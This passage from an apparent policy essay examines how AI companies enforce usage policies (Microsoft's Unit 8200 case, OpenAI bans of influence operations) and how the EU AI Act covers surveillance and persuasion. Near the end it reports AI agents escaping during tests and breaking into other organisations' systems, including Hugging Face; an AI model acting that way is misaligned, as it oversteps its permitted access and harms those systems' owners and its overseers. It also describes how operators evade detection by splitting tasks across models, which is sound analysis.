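Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act raised the harder question of whether the government can compel a developer to supply a model without its restrictions. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that Anthropic would have had to create new versions of Claude that would take part in domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare. It compares this with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

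The comparison is strongest if the Pentagon demands retraining, because Anthropic would have to change what Claude will write and do. It is weaker if the Pentagon only wants two sentences removed from a contract for a model that would already do the work. The courts have not had to rule on either demand, because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

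## How companies enforce usage policies

Anthropic had no way to see whether the Pentagon was complying with the company's two bans. Most companies with a usage policy face a similar problem, because they can act only on breaches they know about. A company may notice a breach on its own systems, but it often learns of one only when an employee, a journalist or another company reports it.

In the most instructive case so far, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit that had apparently been violating Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance for about three years. The case concerned cloud storage and AI services such as translation more than a frontier model, but Anthropic's terms included a similar ban.

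### Phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 of the Israeli army intercepts communications. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, about moving the unit's data to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, Microsoft's engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. Unit 8200 used it to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

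Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure it could keep the calls of millions of people, and Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

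The reporters spoke to 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once. The Associated Press had reported that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, according to Fortune. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms.

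The Guardian and its partners published their investigation on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, and on 25 September it disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

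By then, Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings. It appears to have transferred them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report summarised in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology*. Cutting off Microsoft's services therefore could not end the surveillance programme.

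### What Microsoft could see

Neither Microsoft's staff nor Covington looked at the customer's files in the second review or its follow-up. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, explains that this was because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own records.

| Evidence | Could Microsoft use it? |
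|---|---|
| How much storage the ministry used, and in which country | Yes |
| Which AI services the ministry used | Yes |
| Emails and messages among Microsoft's own staff | Yes |
| The contents of files on Azure | No, because of its privacy commitments |
| What the military did with Microsoft software on its own servers | No |
| What the ministry did on other companies' clouds | No |
| What intelligence officers knew about the project | Only if they talked, and they talked to reporters |

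As a result, Microsoft has never established what the files contained or how the military used them, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) also points out. It disabled the services on circumstantial evidence, though it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

The limits on what Microsoft could see don't fully explain why its first review found nothing, though. The data was in Microsoft's own data centre, and the company presumably had billing records for it in May as well as in September. The big difference was that the second investigators had a specific allegation to check. Someone who has heard that a particular unit is storing phone calls in the Netherlands can look up how much that customer stores there, which is much easier than working out from invoices whether a technology has harmed anyone in Gaza.

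Some of Microsoft's local staff may also have known more than its headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to learn exactly what the project was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". They knew that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio. Microsoft denies having known that anyone was using its services to monitor civilians. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft later investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters, and the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026.

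Asking the customer might not have helped. After the first article appeared, the Israeli army told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and had not done so before. This denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records.

Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more carefully before signing them, and to revisit how its policies apply when a project changes or a war breaks out. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously. The company is also changing how it oversees staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments, as Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. This matters because these employees may be legally barred from telling Microsoft what a customer is doing.

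These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but they still depend on somebody noticing and speaking up. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* observes that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than criticism from its staff. Employees had been protesting for months, and one interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025.

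A regulator might be able to find out more than Microsoft did. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, has complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. Microsoft has its European headquarters in Ireland, and EU law lets the commission demand evidence regardless of what Microsoft has promised its customers. But the group, like Microsoft, acted only after the press had revealed the archive.

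### Whom OpenAI bans, and how it finds them

A company that runs a frontier model on its own servers can detect misuse more easily than a storage provider can. Microsoft can store a recording without knowing what is in it, but a model has to process a request to answer it, so the developer can check the request automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this and publish reports on some of the accounts they ban.

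OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a surveillance operation it calls "Peer Review", run by a group of accounts that probably originated in China. Its members asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that would monitor Western social media for posts about protests and other topics sensitive to the Chinese government. OpenAI learned about the tool because its makers used ChatGPT for this work. They claimed to have sent results to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this, and the number of people the tool watched is not publicly known. The tool itself seems to have run on Meta's Llama.

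By banning these accounts, OpenAI took away the developers' programming assistant. It could not switch off the surveillance tool.

In the influence operations, too, the model does a small part of the work, and a request for help with that part exposes the rest of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an address in Israel. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for English social media posts, and told it to remove any linguistic clues to their nationality. One also asked for logos for a dozen Telegram channels about politics in Germany, the US and other countries.

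OpenAI's investigators started with the social media posts, which led them to the institute's website. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among the institute's experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favored Russia. The investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, sometimes with the wrong author's name. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

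Few people saw the posts, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level Brookings Institution measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

A second Russian operation reached Category Five, the highest level OpenAI has given any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation worked through a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. It mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk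 (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Some of their false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them.

Mostly, however, the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior about how the campaign was going. Neither a test of persuasive skill nor a filter that looks only for propaganda would flag a progress report. OpenAI learned a great deal about the operation from the reports, though the operators had reason to exaggerate their success to their superior.

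OpenAI announced a ban on an Iranian operation the same day in October. The operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They asked ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. The first article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, so the operation had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI announced the ban. The operators also mass-produced social media comments, which attracted little attention by comparison.

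In all three influence cases, the campaign's reach depended more on people and institutions than on ChatGPT. The operators needed editors who accepted articles from strangers, or local researchers who trusted their employer. This fits the earlier point that a model's skill in one conversation is a poor predictor of the harm a campaign can do with it.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported banning a commercial influence service that ran over 100 fake political personas for clients in different countries. The service used Claude to write some of the comments and to decide when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

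Account bans seem to work reasonably well against people like these, who use a public product and leave a long record of requests. They work less well against people who can come back under another name. The Russian and Iranian operators all connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

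Published cases also can't show how many operations a company misses, because they include only operations that its investigators found and chose to write about. Investigators are also more likely to find careless operators than careful ones.

### Where detection fails

A developer loses most of these advantages when a model runs somewhere else or when it keeps no record of the requests.

| Setting | What the developer can't see | What enforcement depends on |
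|---|---|---|
| Classified or isolated network | The customer's requests | The customer's honesty, leaks and government inspectors |
| Customer exempt from data retention | Past requests | Automatic checks while the model is answering |
| Sale through another company | Usually the end customer, and often the requests | The reseller's own checks |
| Downloaded model | Everything | Public evidence and lawsuits |

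Developers can't see how their models are used on isolated networks. Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it can't see how customers use its software on their own machines, and Anthropic couldn't see how its models were used on the Pentagon's classified networks. These networks carry much of the most sensitive government work, where a breach could do the most damage.

Data retention matters because mass surveillance may consist of requests that look harmless individually. A customer that asks a model to summarise one person's public posts could be checking a job applicant. If it sends 50,000 such requests in a week, about people who all attended the same march, it is probably surveilling them. A developer can recognise that pattern only if it keeps the requests, or at least statistics about them. OpenAI normally keeps the requests that businesses send through its API for up to 30 days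 to check for abuse, but lets some approved customers opt out.

When a model is sold through a reseller, the developer and the reseller share responsibility for enforcing the usage policy. Anthropic's models reached some government users through Palantir, and Amazon sells them through its Bedrock service, where it tells customers that model developers don't see their prompts. Amazon can look for abuse itself, but it has to enforce another company's policy on its own paying customers. Developers can also have trouble tracing misuse when a business builds an app on their model, because they may see all the requests coming from one account without knowing which of the app's users sent each one.

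Splitting the work among several models also helps users avoid detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one model. Suppose an operator has one company's model translate stolen messages, a second company's model sort them by name and a third company's model write threats to the people named. The first two companies would see ordinary office work, and the third would see the threats but not where the names came from. Companies can partly fix this by sharing what they find.

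Usage policies are hardest to enforce on downloadable models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models under a licence whose acceptable-use policy bans military uses, espionage, disinformation, and collecting sensitive information about people without the legally required rights and consent. A user who breaks the policy can lose the licence and must then delete the model. As written, these terms cover surveillance and political influence better than any capability threshold does.

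In practice, Meta has almost no way to check whether users follow its policy. A downloaded copy doesn't send usage data to Meta, and its owner can retrain it to remove any refusals. The policy gives the public an address for reporting violations, but an outsider will rarely know which model a secret programme is using.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy. The breach became known because the researchers had described their work in an academic paper. Meta seems to have had little recourse, since it could not disable the model or expect a Chinese court to order the army to delete it.

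A few days later, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, despite the general ban on military use. So whether the ban applies depends partly on who the user is, and the exempt agencies include some of those best able to conduct mass surveillance.

The licence could still deter a large company that has assets in the US and a reputation to protect. It does little to deter anyone else, and they can choose a model without such terms anyway. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits any use.

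### The privacy cost of monitoring

Companies could catch more misuse by watching their customers more closely, but that is a form of surveillance. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. A hospital may want its requests deleted at once because they contain patients' records, and a newspaper may want the same because its requests could identify a source. A developer that keeps everything to catch misuse also creates an archive that hackers can steal and governments can demand.

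Even an accurate monitor would expose many innocent people's conversations to human review. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a day and its software flags one in a thousand. Staff would have to read 100,000 conversations a day, which at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Nearly all the users whose conversations they read would have done nothing wrong.

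Microsoft's refusal to open its customer's files is easier to defend in this light. To confirm what was in the archive, investigators would have had to listen to Palestinians' private phone calls, intruding on the same people a second time. Other customers would also have worried that Microsoft might open their files whenever a newspaper made an allegation.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for not monitoring government agencies than for not monitoring individuals. An agency has no private life, and the people in its files may need protection from it. Yet ordinary users often get less privacy than agencies do. OpenAI's investigators read what suspicious ChatGPT users typed, including drafts of letters to their superiors, while Microsoft would not look at the files of a defence ministry that it suspected of mass surveillance. The two companies were selling different products under different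 promises, but if the aim is to protect people from the most powerful customers, those customers should get more scrutiny than ordinary users, not less.

Companies could also learn a lot without reading anyone's data. In 2022 Microsoft could have asked why an intelligence unit needed to store so much audio, and put the answer in the contract. It could have asked again whenever the amount of storage grew tenfold. A customer could lie, but a written lie would give the company firmer grounds for ending the contract than a pattern of storage bills would. Companies could then have an independent auditor inspect the data only when there was specific evidence of a breach. On classified networks, this would work only if the government permitted the inspection.

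Monitoring also gives companies power over political speech. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reported that the company had banned accounts, probably from China, that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for rising electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint, and OpenAI needs the data centres. OpenAI says it banned the accounts for covertly manipulating a legitimate debate, which would be a good reason whichever side they took. But the decision depends on OpenAI's judgement of who was behind the accounts, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

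## The EU AI Act

The European Union has put rules on AI models and their uses into law, whereas a company can rewrite its own usage policy at any time and decides how hard to look for breaches. The AI Act took more than three years to agree, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly introduction to the law. Legislators thought existing law left gaps in protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights from AI. They also feared that member states would otherwise each write their own rules.

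The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but parts of it do not apply yet. One part covers the developers of general-purpose models, and a training-compute trigger determines which of them have the heaviest duties. Another part covers particular uses, such as profiling suspects or influencing votes, regardless of the model.

### When a model poses a systemic risk

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

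A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators would struggle to measure that directly, so the Act presumes it of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For language models, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

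Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, exceeding it.

The developer of a model above the threshold can try to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. One ground is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This criterion depends on how many businesses have access to the model, not on what they do with it.

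The developer of a model in this group must test it, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks include those that come from how people use the model, so the developer of a capable model must also consider its use. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

However, the definition of systemic risk limits that duty. Mass surveillance meets the first part of the definition, which covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, far more easily than the second, which requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that the police data unit in the earlier example could match number plates to names with a much older model. That argument is weaker for a system that reads a million private files, because a better model can make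 sense of messier records.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties in a few general sentences. Independent experts turned these duties into detailed commitments in a voluntary code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. Other developers must show this some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list of signatories.

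Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They consider what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access it has, and then decide whether each risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

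The wider duty could bring surveillance into a developer's risk assessment, but the published frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no thresholds for surveillance, discrimination or loss of privacy. The framework that OpenAI wrote partly to satisfy the code covers only the four specified risks.

That doesn't prove a breach. Signatories also send confidential reports on their models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and may discuss fundamental rights there. They may also have considered surveillance and concluded that it isn't a systemic risk as the Act defines it, but the public can't tell whether they did either.

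The code's standard for manipulation is more demanding than some signatories' published practice. It calls for measurable risk tiers for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Google DeepMind's critical level for manipulation is at least an attempt at this, but OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, which seems hard to reconcile with the code.

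The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessments and complement pre-release tests. Such information would be especially useful for assessing manipulation, which is hard to test for before release, but the regulator would get it mostly from the developers.

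### Banned uses

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices. The bans apply to models of any size, and to police forces as well as companies. Five of them concern surveillance or political persuasion.

| Banned practice | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
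| Building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Covers only faces |
| Inferring someone's politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Covers only biometric data, with an exception for some police work |
| Identifying people in public in real time by their biometrics, for law enforcement | Exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing imminent threats and locating suspects in serious crimes |
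| Using manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour | The practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to |

The surveillance bans mostly cover cameras and faces, but a language model works mainly with text and records. One ban stops police from using a face scan to guess that a woman is a socialist, but it doesn't stop them from having a model infer the same thing from ten years of her posts. Data protection law may stop that, and so may the ban on predicting crime if the police then treat her politics as a sign that she will offend.

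The word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction is as open to argument as it was in the 2024 US framework. A police force could add one old caution for shoplifting to a profile and claim that the prediction no longer rests solely on profiling, though a court might require the caution to be relevant to the crime in question.

The ban on manipulation has a similar weakness to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The Act's preamble mentions harm to people's health and financial interests. A voter who believes a lie and votes for the wrong candidate has lost something important, but the loss is neither medical nor financial. A chatbot that covertly argues with its users about economic policy would plausibly count as deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show that somebody suffered significant harm.

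The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two further bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, covering realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and child sexual abuse material. It handles the gap between capability and use in an unusual way. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make the material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

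The Act's bans have a use trigger for the customer. For the provider, the trigger combines what the system can do with what the provider has failed to prevent. This works because the forbidden output is easy to recognise, though a forbidden list of protesters looks just like a permitted list of witnesses.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the older bans. But each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so a police force might pay nothing, or much less than a company would, for the same breach.

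### High-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists uses that are legal but high-risk. In policing, they include judging how reliable evidence is, assessing the risk that someone will offend (when not based solely on profiling), and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. In migration, they include assessing whether a traveller poses a security risk and helping to decide asylum and visa applications. For elections, the list covers systems intended to influence the result or how people vote.

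The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it. Public bodies that use one must assess its effects on fundamental rights. Most high-risk systems go into a public EU database, but systems for policing and migration go into a section that only regulators can see, so the public can't check whether the local police have registered a profiling system.

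Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which rules out the police data unit's most obvious way of avoiding the requirements.

General-purpose models complicate this because developers don't usually sell them for a particular purpose. If a police force takes a general assistant and uses it to profile suspects, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original company must then cooperate, which under the 2026 amendment includes describing the system's known failures and giving access for testing. The company does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk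 one.

One sentence in a usage policy can therefore relieve a company of a legal duty. The police would be breaking the company's terms, but they would also have to prove the system was safe themselves, with less help from the company that knows it best.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that also added the two new bans, postponed the high-risk duties a week before they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the same date applies to those for migration.

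| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including policing, migration and elections | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

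High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin are generally exempt from them until their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2030 as the end of this exemption. A police force that buys a profiling system in 2027 could therefore use it for years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

The delay followed a long campaign by businesses that considered the Act too broad. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, refused to sign the Code of Practice that month because he thought it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

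Legislators partly agreed. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they acknowledged that the burden of compliance has been "heavier than expected", but attributed this to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities rather than to the list of high-risk uses. This explanation is partly fair, since a company can't easily prove that its system meets a standard that hasn't been written yet. The amendment kept policing, migration and elections on the list.

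The complaint about breadth is much stronger for some uses than for others. A small firm that sells software for sorting job applications has to document, test and register it, which may cost more than the firm earns from its first customers. The complaint is weaker for police profiling, because police forces don't depend on sales to survive and the people they profile can't opt out. The Omnibus nevertheless gave both uses the same 16 extra months.

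### Enforcement so far

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Detailed rules for evaluations and fines followed on 10 August. They cover, among other things, how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission picks independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

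The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of uses that developers can't see.

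The first serious test of the Act concerns AI agents that broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

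Some lawyers object that the agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from development as well as from use. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover a model that hacks a company before its release, even though it would cover the same attack afterwards.

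Constantin quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests also concern "monitoring how models are used", so the office has at least begun to ask about use. However, its known investigations are about models that acted against their developers' wishes, rather than models that did what customers asked.

National authorities enforce most of the bans. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices, which covered telemarketing and other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The agency enforces the bans on manipulation and face scraping, while the Danish data protection authority enforces those on predicting crime and on inferring political views from biometric data, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for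 AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*.

Supervision of a single system can also be split. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but national authorities supervise the outside customers that use them. If a police force misuses an assistant that OpenAI built on its own model, the AI Office may be responsible for supervising OpenAI and the national regulator for supervising the police.

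### The national security exclusion

The Act's largest exemption is in Article 2(3). According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. A private contractor that analyses phone records for an intelligence service is therefore exempt along with the service. The Act's bans don't apply either, so it doesn't stop a security service from scraping facial images from across the internet.

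Because the Act's national security exclusion covers AI systems, while the duties on developers apply to models, a developer whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold would still have to assess the model's systemic risks even if an intelligence service were among its customers. But the Act would not require the developer to find out what the service was doing with the model.

The Commission's original proposal excluded only military systems, as ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) points out. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law in The Hague, wanted the scope clarified so that the Act would protect fundamental rights adequately. Governments instead pushed for a narrower scope and got an exclusion for national security too.

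They had a serious legal argument, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state alone. A European regulator with access to an intelligence service's systems would also learn things that governments don't share even with allies. Intelligence services remain bound by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021, for example, the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's regime for intercepting communications in bulk had lacked adequate safeguards.

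*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a critique on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), for example, the Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security when it orders telecoms companies to keep or hand over data. A future ruling might therefore narrow the exclusion. The critique also points out that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice, since terrorism, for example, is both a threat to the state and a crime that police investigate.

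The Act's national security exclusion applies only to systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, so a system also used for law enforcement does not fall entirely outside the Act. Suppose a company sells an analysis system to an interior ministry, which gives accounts to the police and the domestic intelligence service. According to the Act's preamble, the company must make the system comply because one of its purposes is law enforcement, and the police must follow the rules when they use it. The intelligence service can use the same system for national security without following them.

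The same applies if an agency buys a system for intelligence work and later lends it to detectives, even temporarily. From then on, whoever uses it for policing must make sure it complies.

These rules are sensible in principle, but they depend on somebody knowing the purpose of each search. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, also has police powers and investigates terrorism for the courts. An officer there might look up a man's contacts to protect the state, then look them up again later that day to build a criminal case, using the same software and perhaps the same query. Anyone checking the purpose would have to rely on what the officer says or enters in a log.

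It is also unclear how the Act applies when one agency shares only the result of an AI analysis with another. If an intelligence service runs the analysis on its own system and sends the police a list of 200 names, the police haven't used an AI system. They may still need a legal basis to receive the names, but the Act's requirements for testing, logging and oversight would be easy to avoid.

The Act also applies mainly to the EU market. If a European company sells a surveillance system only to a government outside the EU, EU export rules chiefly govern the sale.

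### One model in four deployments

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, signs the Code of Practice and concludes that every systemic risk is acceptable. Four customers in the same EU country then use the model, and the developer's duties for it are the same in all four cases.

| Deployment | Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Police profiling | Banned if it predicts crime solely from a profile; otherwise usually high-risk under Annex III | The ban applies; the high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
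| An intelligence service's analysis | None, if the purpose is exclusively national security | Excluded by Article 2(3) |
| Voter targeting | High-risk if the system is intended to influence votes and voters see its output | The high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Campaign logistics | None specific to the use | Exempt by the wording of Annex III |

A police force might use the model to rank 50,000 residents by how likely they are to commit a burglary. The Act has banned this since February 2025 if the ranking uses only age, address, debts and friends. If detectives already have evidence linking some of these people to burglaries and the model helps them assess that evidence, the Act allows the use but classifies it as high-risk.

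A list of people likely to attend a lawful demonstration is harder to classify. Attending such a demonstration isn't a crime, so the ban on predicting crime doesn't apply. The high-risk entry for profiling covers work on criminal offences, which gives the police an incentive to say they aren't investigating any. A regulator might instead rely on the entry for assessing people's personality traits and characteristics. The EU's data protection directive for police would also apply, and it lets them process data revealing political opinions only where strictly necessary.

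**Intelligence analysis.** The intelligence service gives the model the same residents' phone records and asks who might have ties to a foreign government. None of the Act's provisions on use apply, even though this analysis may be more intrusive than the burglary ranking. The service has to follow national surveillance law, so residents' protection depends on the country they live in.

A political party might use a model to predict which voters are wavering and write a message to each of them. From December 2027, the Act will treat this use as high-risk. If the party has adapted a general assistant for the purpose, it will have the provider's duties, including documenting and testing the system. Nothing on the high-risk list limits how many voters the party contacts or how persuasive its messages may be. If the party uses a chatbot, it must already tell voters that they are talking to a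 machine.

The party could try to avoid the high-risk rules by using the model only to score voters and having a volunteer write the messages. Annex III exempts systems whose output voters don't directly see, such as tools for organising a campaign, and no voter would see the scores. But the party would have to argue that scoring voters is a kind of organisation, which is hard to defend because choosing whom to persuade is a large part of persuading people. OpenAI's campaigning rules are stricter because they ban working out which voter should get which message.

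A separate EU regulation on political advertising covers part of the gap. Since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target political adverts online has had to collect the data from the person concerned and get their explicit consent. A political party couldn't lawfully target its online adverts using shopping records bought from a data broker, but it could still try to use them to decide who to visit, subject to general data protection law.

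**Campaign logistics.** The same party uses the model to plan routes for 300 canvassers, order leaflets and book halls. Annex III explicitly exempts this use, and rightly so, since a bad route wastes the canvassers' time but harms nobody. However, the routes also determine which voters the campaign talks to. If the model leaves out every street where the party expects to lose, voters there won't be canvassed, and the voters who are canvassed will meet a volunteer, not the model.

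## California's laws on frontier models and election deepfakes

California regulates AI models and their uses in separate statutes, whereas the EU put both sets of rules into a single act. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers the developers of the largest models and concerns only catastrophes. Other California laws cover particular uses. Two of these, AB 2655 and AB 2839, were meant to keep deceptive AI-generated media out of elections, but a federal judge struck both down.

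### Which developers SB 53 covers

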